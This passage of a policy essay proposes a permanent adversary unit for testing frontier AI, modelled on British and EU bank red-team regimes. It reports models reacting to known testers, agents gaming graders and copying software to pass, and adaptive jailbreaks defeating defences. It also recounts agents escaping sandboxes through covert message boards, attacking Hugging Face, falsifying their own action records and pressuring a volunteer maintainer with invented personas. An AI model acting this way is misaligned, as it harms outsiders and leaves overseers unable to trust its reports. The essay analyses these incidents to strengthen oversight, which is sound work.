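Compared with members of the public, the well-known AI people left Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said. Claude was also 1.5 percentage points less confident about the hard problems and scored answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. It refused requests about as often as before.

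These averages are small, but a few names had much larger effects. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, lowered Claude's confidence in its own behaviour by 5 points and made it 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. The name of the linguist Emily Bender made it 14 points more likely to be suspicious. Askell's name also lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models tested from six families, and the change was statistically significant for 16.

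In its visible reasoning during the main experiment, Claude raised the possibility of a test in only 1.5 percent of trials and commented on who the user was in only 0.8 percent. Yet Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5, the model used in three of the four tasks, voiced awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models. Both findings could be right, since different tests prompt different remarks and the Transluce researchers saw only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning.

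A model can respond to being tested even when its reasoning doesn't mention the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to write code differently in tests. They then removed from its reasoning every mention of a test that they could detect, but a gap of 7 percentage points in its behaviour remained.

The Transluce study used short, fixed questions, and much of it measured what Claude predicted about itself, so it can't show whether a famous red teamer would find Claude harder to jailbreak. In a smaller experiment that came closer to testing this, the researchers invented Anthropic employees and told Claude that their job was to red team it for misbehaviour. Claude became less confident and reasoned more often. With some of these employees, it reasoned about being in a test in 48 percent of its responses.

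This is a problem for permanent units, whose members' names and employers may become well known, especially if they publish their work. Airport screeners could similarly come to recognise testers who visited too often. But a red team can disguise itself more easily than an airport tester can, for example by changing its email address. It can also repeat the same attack under several identities and compare the results. The study is therefore a stronger argument against letting a unit become well known than against making it permanent.

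### Models that cheat

Some models also look for ways to pass a test without doing the work. Hobbhahn described models searching for the file that contained the grading program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. It found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, copied the original software and submitted the copy. The agent's reasoning included a brief question about whether this was allowed.

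OpenAI also found that complicated cheating of this kind became more common during one training run, and that the training rewarded it. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the model was getting better at its tasks.

People who have read hundreds of records from the same test should be better at spotting a result that is too good to be true. That favours a permanent team, but only if its members have time to read the records. OpenAI had plenty of permanent staff, yet it found the copied software while investigating a much more serious incident.

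### Attackers that are software

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which can make it look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally let almost no attacks through. The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence, usually a program that kept revising its attempts according to what had worked, and most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. One defence had stopped all but 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attacks beat it 96 percent of the time.

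The researchers had a lot of computing power and, in many cases, detailed feedback from the defence, so ordinary criminals would probably do worse. Even so, the results are evidence against replacing the attackers with a library of past attacks. Testers can use a library to check whether an old weakness has come back, but not to find out what someone would try after the old attacks stopped working.

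Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they attacked. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100 percent of the time. Because the comparison was between hundreds of people and one program, the result supports using varied attackers at least as much as using experienced ones. Automated attack software has also improved since 2025, although the British institute's experts still found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI's huge automated search had missed.

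Some defences hold up better. *CommandSans* (2025) reports that expert attackers found only two strategies that worked against its filter, which removes hidden instructions from what an agent reads. The attackers had the filter's source code and a full description of the system. The developers then retrained the filter, and it stopped every variant that had succeeded. However, this retest covered only a fixed list of known attacks. The experts had attacked only the earlier version, and a permanent team would be available to attack the new one.

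Software can also store some of what a unit's members would otherwise have to remember. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts automated attackers by what they store. Some store individual prompts, others store a varied archive of attacks, and the most advanced store families of attacks or the programs that produce them. An organisation with good tools of this kind would lose less knowledge when an experienced red teamer resigned.

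People still have to decide which harms to look for and to check the results. Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks by hand, because attackers can fool an AI judge much as they fool the model under test. Automation therefore shifts the case from a large permanent staff to a small one that maintains the tools, since an attack program that nobody updates will gradually become another fixed test.

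### A new target every few months

The opposing force at Fort Irwin could imitate the Soviet army for decades, but AI red teams have much less time with each target. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to GPT-5.6 in the middle of the year and GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is dated 9 June. By November Anthropic had released their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

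Individual attacks soon stop working, as Gray Swan's replays on two Google models suggested, but general methods last longer. Nasr and colleagues used the same few approaches, none of them fundamentally new, to beat defences that worked in very different ways.

Measuring instruments also need regular adjustment. Li and colleagues found that questions that detected evaluation awareness well in one model could do little better than chance in another. The Transluce researchers similarly found that Askell's name had the largest overall effect on Claude but ranked 45th of 280 on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. AI safety figures still took eight of the top ten places on both models, so the broader pattern carried over.

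A warning sign can disappear from one model version to the next while the problem remains. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30 percent of its reasoning records. Opus 4.7 did so in less than 2 percent, but it still treated users differently depending on who they were. A team that had learned to watch for those remarks might have concluded that the problem was solved.

A permanent unit keeps its methods and its sense of what to look for, but it has to measure the details again for each model. Keeping that knowledge is still a considerable advantage when releases are only months apart, because a new team might spend much of that time getting access and learning the tools.

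A permanent unit may also keep assumptions that are no longer true. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use the open internet in some of its hacking tests because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A newcomer might have asked why the agents needed open internet access.

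### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through a shared service, and they found a way to leave each other messages through it.

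METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face. They had reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the shared service. They used login details they found exposed online, along with further unknown flaws, to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and take a limited amount of private data. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

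In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for the solutions to the exercises. According to METR, however, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

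OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among these.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. Like red teams, METR depended on such records to work out what a model did. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading, so their account of the motive is a well-informed judgement that could be wrong in places.

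OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team rebuilt the shared service after an outage, which happened to erase the board, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed. The tests resumed, and the agents built another board. The FAA's red team had lost findings in much the same way, between permanent offices.

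### The British institute's incident

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Four days later, agents in one of the British institute's tests began acting against outsiders.

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, it found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

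About a fifth of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unauthorised action. This rate is unreliable because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic and OpenAI both replied that the test conditions were unlike ordinary use, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*. They were right, but the volunteer was still a real person.

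The institute can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Evaluation awareness could endanger people as well as distort scores, because an agent that mistakes the real world for part of the test may do things to real people that it would otherwise avoid.

### What the testers changed

Neither organisation had a monitor watching the test as it ran. General security alerts revealed both incidents, about ten days after OpenAI's agents first broke into another company's system and about three days after the British institute's agents began misbehaving. The institute then stopped all its runs within an hour. Both organisations have since announced similar changes.

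| Weakness | OpenAI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the internet | Stronger isolation, so that one break-in should not open a way out | Access only when staff can justify it, with finer controls |
| Nobody was watching | Monitoring of reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Some tasks were impossible or seemed so | Training agents to stop or ask for help | Checks that agents can solve each task as intended |

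OpenAI also expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, and the next incident may look different.

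Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for judging the risk only at the start. He argued that testers should reassess it whenever an agent gains a new ability during a long task (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

Tighter control makes a test less informative. OpenAI found that its models became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software setup that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A test under those conditions would be much safer, but it would reveal less about what a criminal could do with a model after getting past the safeguards.

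Of the four differences, the risk to outsiders is the strongest reason to have a permanent organisation behind the tests. Somebody has to maintain the isolated computers, watch the agents at night, remember the near misses and have the authority to stop everything. Visiting attackers can use such facilities but could hardly build them for a single event. But OpenAI and the institute were both permanent organisations, and they still overlooked the danger. The test environment needs its own adversary, and OpenAI is now building one by having its models continuously attack its isolation barriers.

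## A design for a permanent adversary unit for frontier AI

Bank regulators in Britain and the European Union already do much of what a permanent adversary unit for AI would need to do. They order covert attacks on the live systems of private companies, set the rules for them and follow up on the results. But the attackers can change from one test to the next, so these tests are also an example of the main alternative to a permanent unit.

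### How regulators test banks

In a threat-led test, attackers imitate the criminals or foreign states most likely to target a particular bank. Britain's programme, CBEST, began in 2014 and sets no fixed interval between tests. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a bank can also ask for one. The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an article of its law on digital resilience in finance, requires important financial firms to hold a test at least every three years. Regulators can change the frequency for an individual firm.

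The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers the largest banks, payment companies, exchanges and insurers, unless the regulator decides that a firm's risks do not justify a test. A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from the security staff. An outside company studies the likely attackers and proposes scenarios, and the control team's leader picks at least three. One may be a plausible attack that nobody has seen yet. The red team then has at least 12 weeks to carry out the attacks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it information or access so that it can test the next layer of defence.

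British tests work much the same way. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives an average of 9 to 12 months for the whole process, including about 14 weeks to plan, carry out and review the attack. The regulator must agree to any help the attackers receive, and the attackers note the help in their report.

The two systems differ more on who may attack. In Britain, the attackers must come from an outside company that the Bank of England has accredited and that employs people who have passed specialist exams. In the EU, an outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each. Some firms there may use their own employees if the regulator approves, but every third test needs an outside team, and a mixed team counts as an internal one. An insurer that tested at the minimum rate and used its own employees whenever allowed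 would face a fully external team only once every nine years.

British firms choose and pay their attackers, which gives the attackers a reason to please them. The guide therefore tells attackers to report a firm to the regulator if they suspect it has left vulnerable systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable result. This is a good rule, but an attacker that depends on banks for its income may hesitate to report a bank.

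The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which attackers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as computers without security updates, passwords in spreadsheets and help desks that hardly checked who was calling. That is disappointing after 11 years of CBEST, but the Bank does not publish results for the same firm over time, so outsiders can't tell whether firms improve after a test. The programme is better evidence that regulators can organise covert attacks on important live systems than that the attacks make banks safer.

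### Eleven choices

A unit for frontier AI could borrow many of these rules. The table sets out one possible design. Its deadlines and lengths of service are judgements, because none of the organisations in the earlier cases compared different ones.

| Choice | Proposed design | Main alternative | Main cost of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host body | A public body created by law | An industry group or the developers | Slow to set up and open to political pressure |
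| Funding | Public money agreed for five years | Developers pay for each test | Taxpayers pay even when there is little to test |
| Legal access | A right to test models before and after release | Voluntary agreements | Legal disputes and more places where secrets could leak |
| Permitted attacks | Anything outside a short list of bans | A list of approved attacks for each test | More risk of accidents |
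| Unannounced tests | Only a small control team knows | Agreed dates | Staff may respond as if to a real emergency |
| Adjudication | A panel independent of both sides | The unit or the developer decides | Slower, and needs trusted specialists |
| Constraints | A log of every one as it happens | A summary in the final report | Paperwork and some embarrassment |
| Publication | Results for each named model, without methods | An anonymous yearly summary | May point attackers to the weakest model |
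| Deadlines for fixes | 7 days for temporary protection, 30 for a lasting fix | The developer sets its own timetable | Hasty fixes may block legitimate users |
| Retests | The unit attacks every serious fix | The developer confirms its own fix | Less time to look for new flaws |
| Staff rotation | Most attackers leave after three or four years | Permanent careers | Some skill leaves with them |

### Host, money and legal powers

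Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of getting AI developers to improve their security in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, drawing on seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They expected legally binding government rules to achieve the most security and the best compliance, but also to burden the industry most. Rules for companies that sell to the government would reach fewer developers, and industry certificates or voluntary cooperation would probably be weaker still.

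These are expert judgements about protecting AI developers from theft and sabotage, so they apply only loosely to attacks on safeguards. But the nuclear case supports the same conclusion, because the industry's trade body chose a company that also guarded about half the plants to supply the attack force.

Politicians can put pressure on a government host. A law could reduce this risk by giving the unit's director a fixed term and requiring the director to send every report to the legislature as well as the minister in charge.

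The unit should not have the power to block a release, because if it did, developers would have a strong reason to dispute every attack and ruling, as nuclear plant owners did when a bad exercise counted against them. A separate regulator should decide whether to block a release, using severity thresholds it published in advance. Similarly, the European Commission asks authorities to consider barring officials who manage a bank's test from supervising that bank during the test.

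The best published funding model is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to enlarge the US government's testing centre. It recommends a five-year authorisation, a separate federal budget line and an independent review after three years. This would stop developers from withdrawing money after a bad result, though Congress could still cut the budget.

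The proposal is more cautious about legal powers. It would have the White House study whether the centre needs a right of access to models, or the power to demand evidence after an incident. A permanent unit would need at least the right of access, because a developer with something to hide could otherwise turn it away.

That right need not cover everything a developer has. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send requests and read the answers. At the middle, they can also see parts of the model's internal workings or train it further on their own data. At the highest, they can see everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Many attacks on safeguards need only the lowest level, so the unit should have to justify a higher level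 for each test.

### Rules for the attack

Standing permission would let the unit start an attack without negotiating a new agreement each time, as the Pentagon's persistent force can. The list of banned actions could begin with the EU's rules for bank tests, which forbid attackers to destroy equipment without permission, deliberately interrupt critical services, attack systems outside the agreed scope or leak the results. Afterwards, attackers must remove their tools and securely delete any passwords they captured. Attacks that use AI agents need stricter rules, because agents have already harmed outsiders during tests. The unit should run these attacks on isolated computers, with someone watching who can stop them immediately.

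For an unannounced test, the unit could attack the public version of a model through ordinary customer accounts, so that neither the model nor the developer's security staff would have an obvious sign that it was a test. The unit could then find out whether the filters work, whether staff notice a long series of attacks, and how they respond. A control team inside the company would step in before anyone called the police.

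The unit would also need announced tests, in which the developer switches off some safeguards or lets the attackers see how its monitors reason. The unit should report these separately from its other tests, because the developer's help makes an attack faster.

Before each test, an independent panel should define what counts as a successful attack. This would prevent a developer from making its model look safer through a lenient policy, and prevent the unit from inflating its score with trivial flaws. After the test, the panel would rule on disputed results without knowing which company made the model, with help from specialists in subjects such as biology.

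For every restriction on the attackers, the log of constraints would record who asked for it, why, and what the attackers were about to do at the time. It would also record any help they received, as in Britain. The attackers should send each entry to the panel immediately, so that nobody can change the record once the result is known. With such a log, outsiders would not have had to wait 22 years for the adversary commander's own account of Millennium Challenge 2002.

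### From finding to fix

The Bank of England's yearly report does not name the firms it tested. Anonymity would work less well for AI, because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one had failed. Customers also need to know how well a particular model resists attack. For each model, the unit could publish the type of harmful request, the time the attackers needed, their level of access, the number of constraints and whether the developer had fixed the flaw. It would keep the methods secret, publish only after the deadline for a fix had passed, and disclose any redactions that affected its conclusions.

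The EU's deadlines for banks are too slow for AI. The attackers have four weeks after the attack to write their report, and the defenders have up to ten. Once the regulator confirms that both reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a repair plan. So the plan can arrive more than four months after the attack ended, and the repairs may take much longer. By then an AI developer may have replaced the model.

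The contents of the EU's repair plan are more useful. For every weakness, the firm must explain the underlying cause, name the staff responsible for the repair and describe the risk of doing nothing. At the airports, serious findings stayed open for months before any office took responsibility for them.

A strict deadline also needs an exception. Majumdar and colleagues point out that organisations do not have to address every risk a red team identifies, and some fixes would do more harm than the flaw. A senior executive could accept such a flaw in writing, and the unit would publish the number accepted.

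After an EU test, attackers and defenders replay the attack together, but the regulation doesn't require a new covert attack once the firm has made its fixes. In Britain, the regulator tracks the fixes for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm confirms when it has finished each one. The Bank of England says firms should also check that their fixes work in practice. A permanent AI unit could check each serious fix itself by trying to get around it, a much harder test than repeating the original attack.

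### A permanent unit or rotating testers?

AI regulators could follow the banking model more closely by combining a permanent rulebook with temporary attackers. EU regulators keep small teams that oversee the bank tests and collect lessons from earlier ones, so some knowledge remains when the attackers leave. New attackers bring new methods and have had less time to befriend the defenders. The developer's staff and models are also less likely to recognise them.

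The main drawback is delay. An EU firm has six months from the regulator's notice to submit a document on what the test will cover. In a typical British test, setting the scope, hiring and research take about 16 weeks before the attack starts. A frontier model could be out of date by the time it was attacked. A permanent unit would already have its tools, permission and records, so it could start within days of a release and return a month later to test the fixes.

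The best design is probably a small permanent unit that attacks models throughout the year, combined with an outside team that attacks each major model under the same rules. A few engineers would stay in the unit longer than the attackers to maintain its tools and records. The outside team should not see those records before it starts, because they would steer it towards flaws the unit already knows about. Keeping the teams apart also makes it possible to estimate how many flaws both have missed.

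### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Suppose the permanent unit finds 30 flaws in a model and a separate short-term team finds 20. The unit had already found 12 of those 20, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the flaws in the model, then its 30 flaws imply a total of 50:

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together the teams found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different flaws out of an estimated 50, so about 12 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the fish population of a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

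The estimate is rough even if the teams work independently. If they had found 10 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimate would have been 60. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 42 to 69 flaws in total, which leaves between 4 and 31 unseen.

Similar methods cause a bigger problem. Two teams with the same training and tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, but 50 of them appear only in languages that neither team speaks. The teams could find 30 and 20 of the other 50, with 12 in common. The formula would again give an estimate of 12 unseen flaws, when the true number was 62.

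The outside team should therefore differ from the unit in its languages, professions and methods. But the teams should not divide the model between them, because they would then find too few of the same flaws and the estimate would be too high. The panel must also decide which attacks exploit the same flaw before anyone counts the flaws. In one Gray Swan competition, attackers used nearly identical attacks in 21 scenarios, which could count as one flaw or as 21.

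Testers need a different calculation when every attempt fails. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident that the chance of success is below about 0.3 percent per attempt.

If the chance really were 0.3 percent, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may be enough if it produces a universal jailbreak.

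The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true when an attacker adapts. A skilled attacker learns from each failure, and the chance of success can jump from almost zero to almost one when the attacker finds a weakness. Nasr and colleagues beat most of the defences they retested by adapting in this way. Testers also learn much less from a thousand small variations on an old jailbreak than from a thousand different ideas.

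The 3/*n* bound is still useful for random samples from a fixed collection of attacks, such as the unit's own library. For skilled attackers, the unit should report how long they worked and what kinds of attack they tried.

### Cost and scarce staff

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its enlarged centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. In mid-2025 the existing centre was funded at $10 million a year.

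The larger budget would also pay for research and for emergency advice to the President. The group responsible for red teaming has 25 to 35 percent of the staff, and the same share of the running costs would be about $17 million to $54 million a year. This is a crude estimate of what an adversary unit would cost, because the group has other duties and computing costs do not rise in proportion to staff. But it is modest compared with the $1 billion or more that Anthropic expects to invest in outside evaluation over five years.

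Secure computing would take up much of the setup effort. The proposal suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. However, the most sensitive work would need an isolated facility that could withstand attacks by foreign states, and building one takes a long time. Until it was ready, the unit could attack models on the developer's own computers. The weights would never leave the company, but the company's staff could watch the attackers at work, so this would not suit unannounced tests.

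More funding wouldn't quickly produce more experts. Because qualified testers may be scarce, the EU's rules say that in exceptional cases a bank may hire testers who fall short of the standard, if it takes steps to manage the extra risk. A central unit would at least share rare skills among all the developers, though it would also take some people from the companies' own red teams. Special hiring rules and higher pay, which the Federation recommends, would help, as would recruiting the best attackers from public competitions. Experts may also be more willing to accept a government salary for three years than for a whole career.

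### Leaks, capture and misuse

Developers worry that outside testers will leak their secrets. Hurel and colleagues assessed how much each type of access could contribute to threats such as theft and sabotage. They rated permission to change a model's internal workings the most dangerous, and ordinary requests and test results the least risky overall. Stolen logins, and access that continues after a test ends, make the other threats worse.

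A permanent unit is especially exposed to that last problem, because it would nearly always have access to something. But its logins don't have to be permanent. Each test could have its own logins that expire automatically, and the unit's attackers could use physical security keys and work on systems that don't let them copy the weights out. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for most of the technical controls, and make testers and developers jointly responsible for most of the procedures and contracts.

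Their framework is a sensible starting point, though its risk ratings are judgements based on published research, known incidents and workshops with experts. Google supported the project. The framework covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so a government unit might need extra protection against foreign spies.

Capture is harder to prevent because many of the best recruits will come from AI companies and hope to return. The unit could bar recruits from testing a former employer's models for two years, and rotating staff would limit how long they work with the same defenders. The outside team provides a further check. If it keeps finding serious flaws that the unit missed at one company, the unit may have become too friendly with that company, or its methods may be out of date. The legislature should ask for an explanation in either case.

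The unit's tools could also do harm. After a few years it would have a large collection of working jailbreaks and attack programs, which criminals would want to steal. Its government might want to use them, for example to get a commercial model to help with hacking. The law should forbid the government from using them. The unit should also have to report every serious flaw to the developer within a set number of hours, so that it can't keep one secret for later use. Hurel and colleagues suggest a similar rule for dangerous capabilities that testers discover.

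Bank testers can delete most of what they captured, but an AI unit needs its old attacks to test new models. It could store the working versions on isolated computers, require two people to approve each use and let an outside inspector check the records. These controls would slow the retests. The unit should also hire outsiders to attack its own systems, because anyone who stole its collection could use it against several companies at once.
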